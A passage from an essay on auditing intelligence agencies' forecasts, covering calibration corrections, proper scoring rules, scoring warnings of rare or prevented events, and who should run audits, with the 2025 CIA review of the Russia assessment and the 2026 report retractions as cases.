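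An agency could not easily copy this selection method. The average volunteer answered 65 questions from a common list, so the project could compare people fairly. The 15 Canadian analysts covered different countries and made about 100 scoreable forecasts each over nearly seven years. A manager who ranked them after one year would mostly reward luck and easy assignments.

Agencies have enough data to choose between methods, though, because they can pool forecasts from hundreds of analysts. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers propose checking whether analysts whom managers rate highly for their methods also forecast more accurately. They also propose experiments on "structured analytic techniques", the exercises that agencies teach to counter bias. Every new analyst had to take courses in these techniques, but Tetlock and Mellers found no evidence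 that the techniques worked. Without such tests, agencies can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Lehner and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that experts in other complex fields who rely only on critical review of their own work often learn lessons that measurement shows to be false.

### Correcting forecasts after the fact

If forecasters are consistently too cautious, someone can adjust their numbers without teaching them anything. Mandel and Barnes based their correction of the Canadian forecasts on a standard formula, where f is the original probability and t the corrected one:

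t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When a is 1, the formula leaves forecasts unchanged. Higher values push them away from 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 fitted best, which turns 60 percent into 71, 75 into 92 and 90 into 99. When the adjusted forecasts were not rounded to the steps of the division's own scale, the formula cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

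The effect on overall accuracy was smaller, because the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order and so cannot improve how well they separate events from non-events. The division's Brier score would have improved from 0.074 to about 0.060, entirely through better calibration.

Mandel and Barnes fitted the formula to the same forecasts they used to test it, so the gain will carry over to new ones only if the bias is stable. Their larger 2017 study again found too much caution, which is some evidence that the bias was stable. A proper test would fit the formula to a few years of forecasts and apply it to the next few.

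Other agencies should not copy the Canadian correction. Friedman's officials were right 57 percent of the time when they said they were 90 percent sure, for a Brier score of about 0.35 on those answers. The correction would raise their 90 percent to 99 and worsen the score to about 0.42. Mandel and Barnes advise every organization to study its own forecasts first. They also warn that experienced readers may already take a cautious agency's "likely" to mean "very likely", and would then correct the forecast a second time unless the agency told them about the change.

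The right correction varied even within the tournament. Mellers and colleagues found that the average of many people working separately needed a strong push away from 50 percent. Each person knew something that the others did not, so together they had better grounds for confidence than any one of them had. Ordinary teams needed a smaller push, and teams of superforecasters needed none, because they had already shared what they knew. An estimate that several agencies have negotiated for weeks may be more like a team's forecast than a crowd's average, but finding out how much correction it needs would take a record of past estimates.

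### Hedging, misses and false alarms

Tetlock and Mellers argue that intelligence agencies already face strong incentives, most of them bad. After an agency misses a threat, critics demand that it warn sooner. It lowers its threshold for warning and raises a false alarm, and other critics then accuse it of crying wolf. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". US agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001, and a year later they warned of Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

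An agency can appear to improve when it has only changed its threshold for predicting an event. Suppose an agency assesses 100 authoritarian regimes, of which 50 will collapse. With a low threshold, it might predict 45 of the collapses and raise 25 false alarms, while with a high threshold it might predict 25 collapses and raise 5 false alarms. Under the usual statistical model of such judgments, an agency with the same skill could produce both results. Critics who count only misses or only false alarms will praise or condemn the agency for changing its threshold. A full score counts both kinds of error and can show whether the agency has become better at telling which regimes are unstable.

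Blame also encourages vague writing. Tetlock and Mellers invented a typical passage about North Korea, in which the regime will "quite likely" continue its threats while a change of leader raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" toward either confrontation or conciliation. An analyst who wrote this could claim to have foreseen almost anything, from economic reform to an attack on Seoul. Tetlock and Mellers consider such vagueness a rational way for an agency to protect itself when critics judge it on outcomes nobody could have predicted.

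They therefore want both political parties to agree on accuracy measures before the next intelligence failure. The agencies would give numerical probabilities for clearly defined events, report their scores to Congress and the White House, and compare them with those of outside competitors such as prediction markets. Critics with rival theories would forecast the same questions and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, officials who expect China to expand by force would have to lower their confidence by an agreed amount if China settled its maritime disputes by negotiation.

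Such a system would also separate facts from values. Many officials think a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, and an analyst who agrees may be tempted to exaggerate the danger. Tetlock and Mellers would have the analyst report an honest probability and let the officials decide how much risk to accept. A vice president who thinks even a 1 percent chance of a terrorist bomb justifies action should make that argument to the public instead of pressing analysts for a higher number.

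Tetlock and Mellers admit that the first agency to try this would take a serious risk. Its mistakes would become easier to see, prediction markets might beat it, and its critics might win some of the contests. Officials might then ignore it. Politicians may not want the system either, because it would force them to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one disaster. Friedman notes that US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data because they feared exposing analysts to excessive criticism. No agency has tested whether agreed scores would end the cycle, and opponents could still misuse the results.

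### What a proper scoring rule can prevent

Statisticians call the Brier score a "proper" scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. An analyst who inflates a 10 percent chance of an attack to 40 percent so that officials pay attention can expect a score twice as bad (0.18 instead of 0.09). But this deters the analyst only if the score matters to them. Someone who expects to lose their job over a missed attack will accept a worse Brier score.

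A proper scoring rule does not stop analysts from choosing easy questions. Lower scores are better, and a well-calibrated forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 on average, while one of 97 percent scores about 0.03. An analyst who adds one safe prediction for every hard one can cut their average to 0.12 without telling readers anything new. The tournament had two defenses against this. IARPA chose the questions and left out the easiest, and a volunteer who skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same group or team. An intelligence agency often has no other forecasters on the same question, so it has to compare its analysts' scores with those of a simple rule, such as always forecasting the base rate.

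The rule also cannot score vague forecasts. If auditors drop every judgment containing "could" or "might", analysts can protect their record by using those words whenever they are unsure. Mandel and Barnes scored such judgments as 50 percent in one check, and an audit could always do the same. An analyst who believes an event is 80 percent likely would then expect a score of 0.16 for saying so and a worse score, 0.25, for writing "could". An analyst who has no idea would rightly lose nothing by writing "could".

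Competition can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who wants the best average score should report honest probabilities, but one who only wants to finish first may do better by gambling. Some forecasters in the tournament may have done this, since forecasts made with complete certainty came true 84 percent of the time, while those made at 95 percent came true 90 percent of the time. Moore and colleagues compare the boldest early forecasts to a batter "swinging for the fences". They also worried that ranking people within teams made teammates compete, and in the third year the project ranked whole teams against each other instead. Analysts would have less reason to gamble if their agency gave them their scores privately and did not promote whoever came first.

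## How can warnings of rare events, or warnings that were acted on, be audited?

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, so an auditor has trouble with two kinds of warning. If officials act on a warning and prevent the event, the forecast looks wrong even if it was right. If the event is very rare, decades can pass without it whether the forecast was good or bad. Warnings of catastrophe often have both problems. An auditor can still score parts of these warnings, such as predictions about the steps that would lead to a disaster, but a short record without disasters is weak evidence of whether the warnings were accurate.

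### When a warning changes the outcome

The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972), the review that Richard Helms had requested, says that "theoretically the best estimate is the one which is wrong", because a persuasive warning leads policymakers to prevent the danger it forecasts. The reviewers thought this was rare. Riehle uses the term "self-negating prophecy", from the intelligence scholars Richard Betts and Stephen Marrin, and suggests that it might describe many forecasts of terrorist attacks since 2001, because the authorities stopped the attacks.

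The agencies' validity studies contain two possible cases of warnings that were acted on. In 1955 the agencies suggested that Brazil would move further left. By January 1957 it had taken a moderate course, which the reviewers attributed partly to the army's influence and partly to a US decision to provide substantial economic aid. The analysts may have been right about where Brazil was heading without the aid, or the army alone may have been enough to keep it moderate. The 1961 study on India also attributed some failed predictions to later changes in US policy. The reviewers did not establish in either case that the estimate had prompted the policy.

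A warning can also make the danger worse. Helene Boatner, who ran the CIA's evaluation staff, argued in 1984 that estimates of Soviet weapons may have strongly affected the weapons programs themselves. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which the agencies had greatly overestimated, led to a large US buildup. The Soviet Union responded by speeding up and expanding programs it had already started. An auditor who compares the estimates with the forces the Soviet Union later built is therefore partly measuring the Soviet reaction to the estimates.

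The 1972 review traces a longer chain of events, which began when US analysts judged that by 1972 the Soviet Union could deploy missiles with several independently aimed warheads, accurate enough to destroy protected targets. US officials used this judgment to justify missile defenses around their own missile bases. Those defenses probably helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept limits on missile defense.

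The reviewers were certain that some accurate estimates of Soviet intentions had come to look wrong in this way, though they admitted they could not document such interactions. They may have been right, but the same argument could excuse almost any failed forecast about a rival. An audit could accept it only if records show that officials used the warning in a decision dated before the warning's deadline, and if that decision could plausibly have changed the outcome. According to Riehle, the CIA kept part of such a record from 1955 into the 1960s, when it compiled a quarterly list of the estimates that had contributed to national security policy papers.

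An audit that leaves out every warning officials acted on is simpler, but it is biased toward warnings that nobody used. In October 1990 US intelligence agencies correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break apart and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. The estimate is easy to score because it had little influence, partly because policymakers were preoccupied with the Soviet Union. If the government had acted on it and kept the peace, such an audit would have excluded one of the agencies' best forecasts.

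### Scoring a warning that officials acted on

One remedy is to make the forecast conditional on policy. In 1955, for example, analysts could have given Brazil a 60 percent chance of moving left without new US aid and a 30 percent chance with it. Because the United States sent the aid and Brazil stayed moderate, an auditor would score the 30 percent forecast, giving a Brier score of 0.09 instead of the 0.36 that the 60 percent forecast would have received.

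This works only if analysts know which policies the government is considering and can define them clearly. It also leaves the "no aid" forecast unchecked when aid is sent, so analysts who wanted the aid could write 90 percent instead of 60 without hurting their accuracy score. With many such warnings, the auditor could check the "no aid" forecasts against countries that received none. But officials tend to send aid where they expect the most trouble, so countries with aid may do worse than countries without it even if the aid helps. The comparison is fair only if the two groups were similar to begin with.

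Sometimes an estimate depends on a condition that never occurs. In 1967 the agencies estimated how other countries would react to three kinds of US troop withdrawal from Europe, and none had taken place by 1972. Another estimate described what would follow the death of Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia. He was still alive in 1972, so the reviewers left that judgment "in a kind of limbo". The army overthrew him in 1974 and he died the next year. A later auditor would have had to decide whether the death of a deposed emperor met the condition.

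Auditors can avoid some of these difficulties by scoring forecasts of the steps that lead up to an event. General Martin Herem, who took command of the Estonian Defense Forces in 2018, reportedly told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description". If intelligence raises an alarm and Estonia mobilizes, the mobilization may deter the enemy, and critics will then call the alarm false. Critics will also blame intelligence if war comes without an alarm. An auditor could instead score forecasts of what the enemy does before Estonia responds, such as whether it moves fuel and field hospitals toward the border by a certain date. This assumes that analysts can see those steps and that the steps tend to precede an attack. An enemy might also move the same equipment for an exercise.

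The auditor can also ask what would have happened if nobody had acted. If police arrest a group that has explosives, a target and a date, an attack was probably coming. If officials say only that their precautions must have deterred someone, the evidence is much weaker. A panel could estimate the probability that the attack would have happened, and the auditor could use that number in place of the outcome, much as Mandel and Barnes used 0.25 and 0.75 for unclear results. Suppose analysts gave an attack a 70 percent chance and the panel later concludes that it would have had an 80 percent chance without the arrests. The Brier score is then 0.01, compared with 0.49 if the auditor records that no attack took place. The panel should come from outside the agency and should not know the original forecast, since the agency would benefit from a finding that it had prevented a disaster.

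### What a quiet record can show

Suppose an institution says every year that the risk of a certain disaster in the next 12 months is 1 percent, while its critics say 5 percent. After 20 years there has been no disaster. If the years are independent, the chance of this record is 82 percent (0.99²⁰) under the institution's estimate and 36 percent (0.95²⁰) under the critics' estimate. The record fits the institution's estimate better, but it would not be surprising under either.

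| Yearly statements without a disaster | Chance if the true risk is 1% | Chance if the true risk is 5% | How strongly the record favors 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 73 | 48% | 2.4% | 20 to 1 |

The last column divides the first probability by the second. After a single quiet year, someone who had thought the two figures equally likely would give the institution's figure only a 51 percent chance of being the right one. It takes 73 quiet statements to favor the lower risk by 20 to 1. Favoring a risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent by the same margin would take more than 330.

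One disaster favors the 5 percent figure by 5 to 1. That cancels the evidence from 39 quiet years, though it still would not prove the institution wrong.

Pooling statements from several institutions helps mainly when each statement concerns a separate danger, such as an accident at that company's own site. Ten companies that each issue one such statement a year would produce 73 statements in just over seven years. If all ten refer to the same possible war or epidemic, each quiet year counts only about once. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. For a technology that changes every few months, the quiet years may be evidence about a danger that no longer exists.

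### Forecasts made for 25 years ahead

Some slow-moving dangers happen often enough that forecasts of them can be scored over a few decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and that nobody could fully check until 2022. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also forecast whether borders would change or regions would secede in 40 cases.

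The researchers compared specialists on each subject with well-educated generalists and with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always gives the frequency of change that later occurred. The Brier scores were:

| Question and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
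| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists missed fewer of the countries that went nuclear than the generalists did, and they did not do this by raising more alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the engineering needed for a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

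This is encouraging but limited evidence about long-range warnings. The nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which count twice because forecasters considered them in both years. The researchers chose subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance of doing well, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

The answer scale would have been a serious flaw in an audit of catastrophic risks. Forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10 percent, and the researchers told them to round any chance below 5 percent down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero. Someone who saw a 4 percent risk of disaster gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. The researchers now recommend asking whether the event will ever happen and, if so, by what dates it is 25, 50, 75 and 99 percent likely to have happened.

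The same study shows how misleading a good score can be for an event that has not happened. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The specialists' average estimate was 11 percent and the generalists' was 18 percent. No one used one, and the specialists' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts was 0.01, against 0.06 for the generalists. But if we treat each group's average as a single forecast, 25 years without nuclear use were only 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' forecast as under the generalists'. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk in that period was 5 percent or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, the world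 would have had a 28 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years.

For such events they recommend the logarithmic score because it penalizes confident errors more than the Brier score does. Suppose the true risk is 5 percent. A forecaster who says 0.1 percent has an expected Brier score only about 5 percent worse than one who says 5 percent, but an expected logarithmic score about 74 percent worse. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small risks seriously, but until the event happens, the forecaster who said 0.1 percent has the better score.

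An auditor can check one property of long-range forecasts on the day they appear. If a risk stays the same every year, the chance of at least one event in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

where f is the yearly risk. A yearly risk of 1 percent comes to 22 percent over 25 years and 63 percent over a century. People often anchor on their first number and raise it too little. In the study, most forecasters who gave at least 10 percent for the first five years later fell below what the formula implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. An institution that states a yearly risk of 1 percent and a 25-year risk of 5 percent should explain why it expects the danger to fall. Consistent numbers can still start from the wrong yearly risk, so this check cannot replace the others.

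### Precursors, near misses and lists of dangers

Disasters are rare, but the events that precede them are often more common, so an auditor can use those events to test risk estimates sooner. Suppose every disaster of a certain kind begins with a serious warning sign, and one warning sign in ten leads to a disaster. A yearly disaster risk of 1 percent then implies a 10 percent chance of a warning sign each year, and a risk of 5 percent implies a 50 percent chance. Five years without a warning sign would favor the lower estimate by about 19 to 1. An auditor who counted only disasters would need about 70 years without one to reach the same odds.

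Most of that gain depends on knowing the one-in-ten ratio, which is a guess if there has never been a disaster. The auditor also has to be sure that someone would have noticed and reported the warning signs.

Near misses are hard to count. Tetlock and colleagues asked their 1997 forecasters how often the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to nuclear war, and the answers differed widely. Forecasters who considered nuclear deterrence fragile saw more close calls and also expected a higher risk of nuclear war. Both answers may have come from the same outlook, so the close calls can't be treated as independent evidence for the forecasts. An audit needs a definition of a near miss written before the incidents occur.

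Auditors can also use near misses to test whether a good score was luck. Tetlock and colleagues looked for events between 1997 and 2022 that could easily have gone the other way, and Iran's failure to acquire a bomb was the only moderately plausible nuclear case they found. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they assumed that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, specialists and generalists scored about the same. They chose the cases informally and with hindsight, but the method would suit any institution whose record depends on a few near misses.

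Analysts can also break a forecast into steps. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18 percent chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. The first thinks the regime has only a 20 percent chance of surviving, but a 90 percent chance of building the weapons if it does. The second gives it a 90 percent chance of surviving and a 20 percent chance of building them if it does. North Korea survived and tested a weapon in 2006. The two forecasts get the same overall score, but scoring each step shows that the first person misjudged the regime's survival and the second its weapons program. That would help an official decide whom to consult on each question.

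Capability milestones are often the easiest steps to check. In 1969 Smith defended the agencies' record with the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies wrote in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so by the end of that year. It did so in October 1957. Their forecast for the hydrogen bomb is harder to judge. In March 1953 they said that a Soviet test was possible by mid-1955, and the test came in August 1953. Smith thought this was good or bad "depending on the way one looks at it". Analysts could prevent this ambiguity by giving the dates by which they think an event has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. But a milestone shows only what a country can do, and officials also need to know whether it intends to do it.

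For very unlikely events, it may be more useful to ask whether the analysts had considered the scenario at all. By this test, the September 1962 estimate on Cuba did better than its reputation. Kent's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* quotes its conclusions, which show that the agencies had considered the possibility of medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba and recognized their military value to the Soviet Union. Smith thought the estimate was meant to say that the deployment was unlikely but so dangerous that the government should prepare for it anyway. That would have been sound advice, but an auditor who counted only hits and misses would still have marked the estimate wrong.

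U.S. intelligence agencies have tried several times to ensure that unlikely dangers are considered. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* describes officials in 1978 defending a small warning staff as the CIA director's "insurance" against another Pearl Harbor. Within days of the September 2001 attacks, the CIA created a "red cell" to write unconventional papers meant to provoke thought. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The agencies nevertheless abolished their formal warning structure in 2011.

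An auditor could check how many later surprises had appeared in an agency's warning papers, but would also have to count the scenarios that did not happen, since a long enough list will include almost anything. If outsiders consider 100 dangers plausible and the agency may name ten, choosing at random would catch about a tenth of those that later occur. An agency that caught half of them would be showing foresight.

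### The unequal costs of mistakes

During the Cold War, US analysts often leaned toward the worst plausible case. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of its analysis of the Soviet Union, explains that they feared an underestimate could lead to disaster and thought an overestimate would lead only to "over insurance". It adds that policymakers, not analysts, should have decided whether to plan for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Boatner's account of the missile gap suggests that the analysts also underrated the harm of exaggeration, because the extra insurance may have enlarged the Soviet arsenal.

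If analysts adjust their probabilities to reflect how harmful a mistake would be, an auditor cannot tell whether they misjudged the danger or were being cautious.

Even a small probability of a severe danger can justify action. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and reliably prevents a disaster that would cost $50 billion. The precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 2 percent. If the government acts on 20 separate warnings of 5 percent each, it will spend $20 billion and can expect to prevent one disaster, for an average net saving of $30 billion. Nineteen of the 20 warnings will still look like false alarms, and if an audit penalized analysts for each of them, analysts would learn to stop warning.

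The savings depend on the 5 percent estimate being roughly right. If only one such warning in 200 pointed to a real disaster, the government would spend $200 billion to prevent $50 billion in damage. The auditor therefore has to check how often the danger was real across all warnings of about 5 percent, including the disasters that officials probably prevented.

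## Should audits be internal or public, and who should run them?

Auditors often have to judge whether a warning prevented a disaster or whether a vague sentence came true, and they can lean toward the agency or its critics without breaking any rule. So it matters who they are and who sees their results. The evidence so far favors publishing the overall accuracy of an agency's estimates while withholding the sensitive text. The auditor should have access to the files but not answer to the analysts or to the politicians who use their work. Intelligence agencies have tried parts of this arrangement, and Britain's official economic forecaster publishes its errors every year, as the law requires.

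### Four possible auditors

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit that wrote the estimates | Complete, including drafts and private probabilities | None | To learn, and to look good |
| A separate office in the same agency | Nearly complete | From the authors, but not from the agency's head | To improve the work, for as long as the head wants that |
| A legislature or outside board | Depends on the law and the agency's cooperation | From the agency, but not from politics | To settle a dispute |
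| Independent scholars | Whatever the agency releases or lets them read | The greatest | To publish something new |

The people who wrote an estimate know best what it meant, so they don't need outside readers to interpret it. But they have the most to lose from a bad score, which may help explain why the validity studies were mostly favorable.

Reviewers in a separate office don't have to defend their own estimates, but they work for the same director as the analysts. The CIA's review journal of the 1970s closed within months of its sponsor leaving.

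A legislature depends less on the director's goodwill, but it may not get full access. GAO didn't when it reviewed NIE 95-19 in 1996. A House committee chairman had asked for that review during a fight over missile defense, and legislators tend to lose interest once such a fight ends.

Scholars usually need the agency's permission to study its estimates, or must wait a long time for the estimates to be released. Miller's study of the nuclear estimates of 1957 to 1966, for example, came out in 2021. Scholars may also prefer a striking result to a dull one, but other scholars can criticize their work in print. Mandel published a criticism of Stastny and Lehner's study, and readers of the whole exchange can better judge how far to trust the result.

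The Canadian audit combined several of these types of auditor, since Barnes worked with a government scientist and two experts from outside the division. Its weakness is that Barnes co-wrote the study despite having a stake in a good result.

An auditor who is independent of the analysts may still depend on the people who read their estimates. A president who dislikes an estimate has a motive to discredit it, so a board that the president appoints is independent of the agency but not of its most important customer. This problem became acute at the CIA in 2025 and 2026.

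### The case for secrecy

A public audit can reveal what an agency knows. Suppose one showed that the agency's forecasts of one country's missile tests were always right and its forecasts of another's were usually wrong. The first government would start looking for a leak, and the second would learn that its security worked.

Publishing the reasoning behind an estimate is riskier still. In 2025 the CIA released a review of the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The review disclosed that the judgment about President Putin's wish to help Donald Trump rested mainly on one highly classified report, that the CIA had collected the information in July 2016, and that one official thought "five people read it five ways". Russian counterintelligence officers could use details like these, which an accuracy score would not have revealed, to search for the source.

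Secrecy may also make reviewers more honest. Smith could be blunt about the Soviet estimates in 1958 because no newspaper or senator would quote the study. Analysts who expect a public score may hedge more, and the Canadian analysts were already too cautious without a public audience.

Finally, opponents can quote the errors from a public audit and leave out the rest. If an agency gets 450 of 500 judgments right, its critics can cite the 50 mistakes, and a foreign government could do the same whenever the agency accused it of something.

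The validity studies were frank and secret, so they are a fair test of the case for secret audits. Their reviewers admitted some errors but excused others. No outside economist could object to their mistaken verdict on China's growth, though outsiders might not have known better. It is also unclear how much of the frankness came from secrecy, since each agency was criticizing a joint document and could blame the others.

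### The case for publication

An intelligence agency asks officials and citizens to rely on its judgments, but it usually can't show them the evidence. It could show them how accurate its past judgments have been. When Morell praised the CIA's accuracy without giving figures, nobody outside the agency could tell whether to believe him.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the audit. An auditor may choose easy questions, resolve unclear cases generously or compare the score with a weak benchmark, and colleagues who share the same habits may not notice.

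Intelligence agencies may have the most to gain from publishing their audits. The public hears mostly about their famous failures, so if the agencies are right as often as Morell suggested, a published record would be their best defense. But agencies with poor records would have the most reason to refuse, so if publication is voluntary, the published scores will make the profession look more accurate than it is.

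Canada's audit shows how much an agency can publish without revealing its sources. In Policy Options, Mandel gave the overall results and a few edited forecasts. A foreign government would learn nothing useful from one of them, which predicted that distrust between "Country X and Group Y" was almost certain to prevent a stronger alliance.

When auditors publish their data but keep the questions secret, readers can check the arithmetic but have to trust the auditors about the outcomes. Nobody outside could check, for example, whether Country X and Group Y had really stayed apart. Tetlock and Mellers used the published data to examine whether the questions had been easy, but couldn't settle this without seeing the questions.

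The Canadian case provides little evidence about whether publication makes analysts hedge, because they wrote many of the forecasts before the first results came out. It is also unclear whether officials would have let Mandel publish a bad score.

### The 2025 review of the Russia assessment

In December 2016 President Obama ordered US intelligence agencies to assess Russian interference in that year's election. They finished a classified assessment on December 30 and published a shorter version in January 2017. They judged that Putin had "aspired" to help Trump win. In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered a review of how the agencies had reached their conclusions, and the CIA assigned it to career staff (CIA 2025).

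The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes a rushed process. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to agree on it with other agencies. The agency heads insisted on attaching a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump, although the CIA's senior managers for Russia objected. The reviewers also found that the judgment that Putin wanted to help Trump did not deserve the "high confidence" that the CIA and FBI gave it, and that the National Security Agency's "moderate confidence" was closer to the standard. But they thought that much of the work, which drew on 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, was stronger than most assessments, and they called the assessment as a whole "defensible".

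Ratcliffe did not mention that verdict when he released the review. According to The Japan Times, he wrote on X that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". Democrats also used the review selectively. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report*, which rebuts claims about the same assessment, cited the CIA's reviewers to support its statement that the dossier had played no role in the conclusions. The 2016 assessment did carry a disclaimer to that effect. But the reviewers also found that its main text cited the dossier as support for the judgment about Trump, and that this had damaged the judgment's credibility.

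This episode supports the fear of misuse, but because the CIA had released the review itself, readers could compare it with what politicians claimed. On the day of the release, the political scientist Brian Taylor told the Associated Press that the review did not even address the underlying evidence (republished by Syracuse University's Maxwell School as *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia’s Support*, 2025). A week later, DiResta (2025) pointed out in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* that the review concentrated on a single sentence of the assessment. If Ratcliffe had published only a summary, neither could have made these checks.

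The review also supports using internal auditors. Career staff defended most of the assessment even though the President had called Russian interference a hoax and the director had ordered the review.

The reviewers did not try to find out whether the judgment about Putin was true, which would have been hard because no later event shows what Putin wanted in 2016. They came closest when they checked an ambiguous clause against the raw intelligence and found that the authors had read it correctly.

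### The retractions of February 2026

On February 20, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the President appoints, had selected them after reading hundreds of CIA reports from the previous ten years. An internal review led by Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, agreed with the board. The CIA said the 19 reports fell short of its analytic standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration".

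According to The Independent's *Trump’s CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*, the CIA withdrew 17 reports completely and pulled two for revision. An unnamed senior CIA official said the reports dealt with inappropriate topics and in some cases relied on biased sources. The agency released redacted copies of three of the reports, about women in violent white extremist movements (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020).

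Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected the same day. He argued that intelligence professionals, not a politically appointed board, should decide which analysis is acceptable (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, welcomed the decision. He said he had sent such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence" (quoted in Lyngaas, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, 2026).

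Former analysts disputed the CIA's reasons. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the President's daily briefing, read the three reports and found that they made clear judgments, cited their sources and gave no policy advice. He argued in The Contrarian that a sensitive topic is not evidence of bias, because analysts follow the questions that policymakers ask. He accepts that agencies should enforce their standards but thinks they should do it internally, because analysts learn from public retractions which conclusions bring punishment.

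An internal process might not have prevented this, though. The CIA's internal review agreed with the board, but Ellis reported to Ratcliffe, so its agreement added little independent evidence. Warner's demand that professionals decide has the same problem if their superiors can overrule them.

The board and the CIA judged how analysts had chosen their topics and handled sources and bias, but published no finding on whether the reports' judgments had come true. An accuracy audit could have checked some of the judgments in the three released reports. Stimson (2026), in *CIA retracts, revises 19 past intelligence assessments deemed politically biased*, quotes a forecast from the 2020 report that the pandemic "will probably undermine efforts to address population pressures" in developing countries. An auditor could check whether access to contraceptives fell and by how much, but would have to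 define what counts as an effect on those "efforts". The 2015 report said that public opinion and competition from Islamists were "probably" behind governments' tough treatment of LGBT people. No later event would clearly confirm or refute that explanation.

Only the 2021 report received anything like an accuracy check, and that check came from a critic of the retractions. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) compared the report's main judgment, that women were emerging as key players in the movement, with later events and found that it had held up well. It cited Dallas Humber, who received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025 after recruiting and producing propaganda for a white supremacist network. Humber's prominent case fits the judgment but does not establish a trend, and Stabile chose the report to defend it. Outsiders can't run even this test on the 16 reports that the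 CIA didn't release.

The CIA's announcement also didn't give the exact number of reports the board examined or explain how it picked the 19. If the board read 400 reports, it faulted about 5 percent of them, and nobody can say whether a different board would have picked the same ones. Stabile notes that the board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who became prominent by disputing intelligence about foreign interference in the 2016 election. The announcement cited two recent military operations as examples of analytic excellence, so the CIA handpicked its successes as well as its failures.

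Analysts seem to have become more careful about what they write. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which CIA analysts worried that political influence was harming their objectivity. The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* quotes Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, as saying that analysts are "hesitant to write" on topics that might be controversial. Himes is a party to the dispute, and the retractions are only one possible cause. Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026) mainly blames firings and the withdrawal of security clearances. In May 2025, for example, the Director of National Intelligence dismissed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council after it reportedly contradicted the administration about Venezuela.

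An accuracy audit would not detect analysts avoiding controversial subjects. Their score may even improve if they cover only the safe ones. Auditors would also have to track which topics an agency stops covering.

Congress may investigate next. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and plan to examine the administration's handling of the agencies. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers. Congressional committees can get evidence that scholars can't, but a Democratic majority has as strong a motive to find political interference as the President's board had to find liberal bias.

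### Economic forecasters who publish their errors

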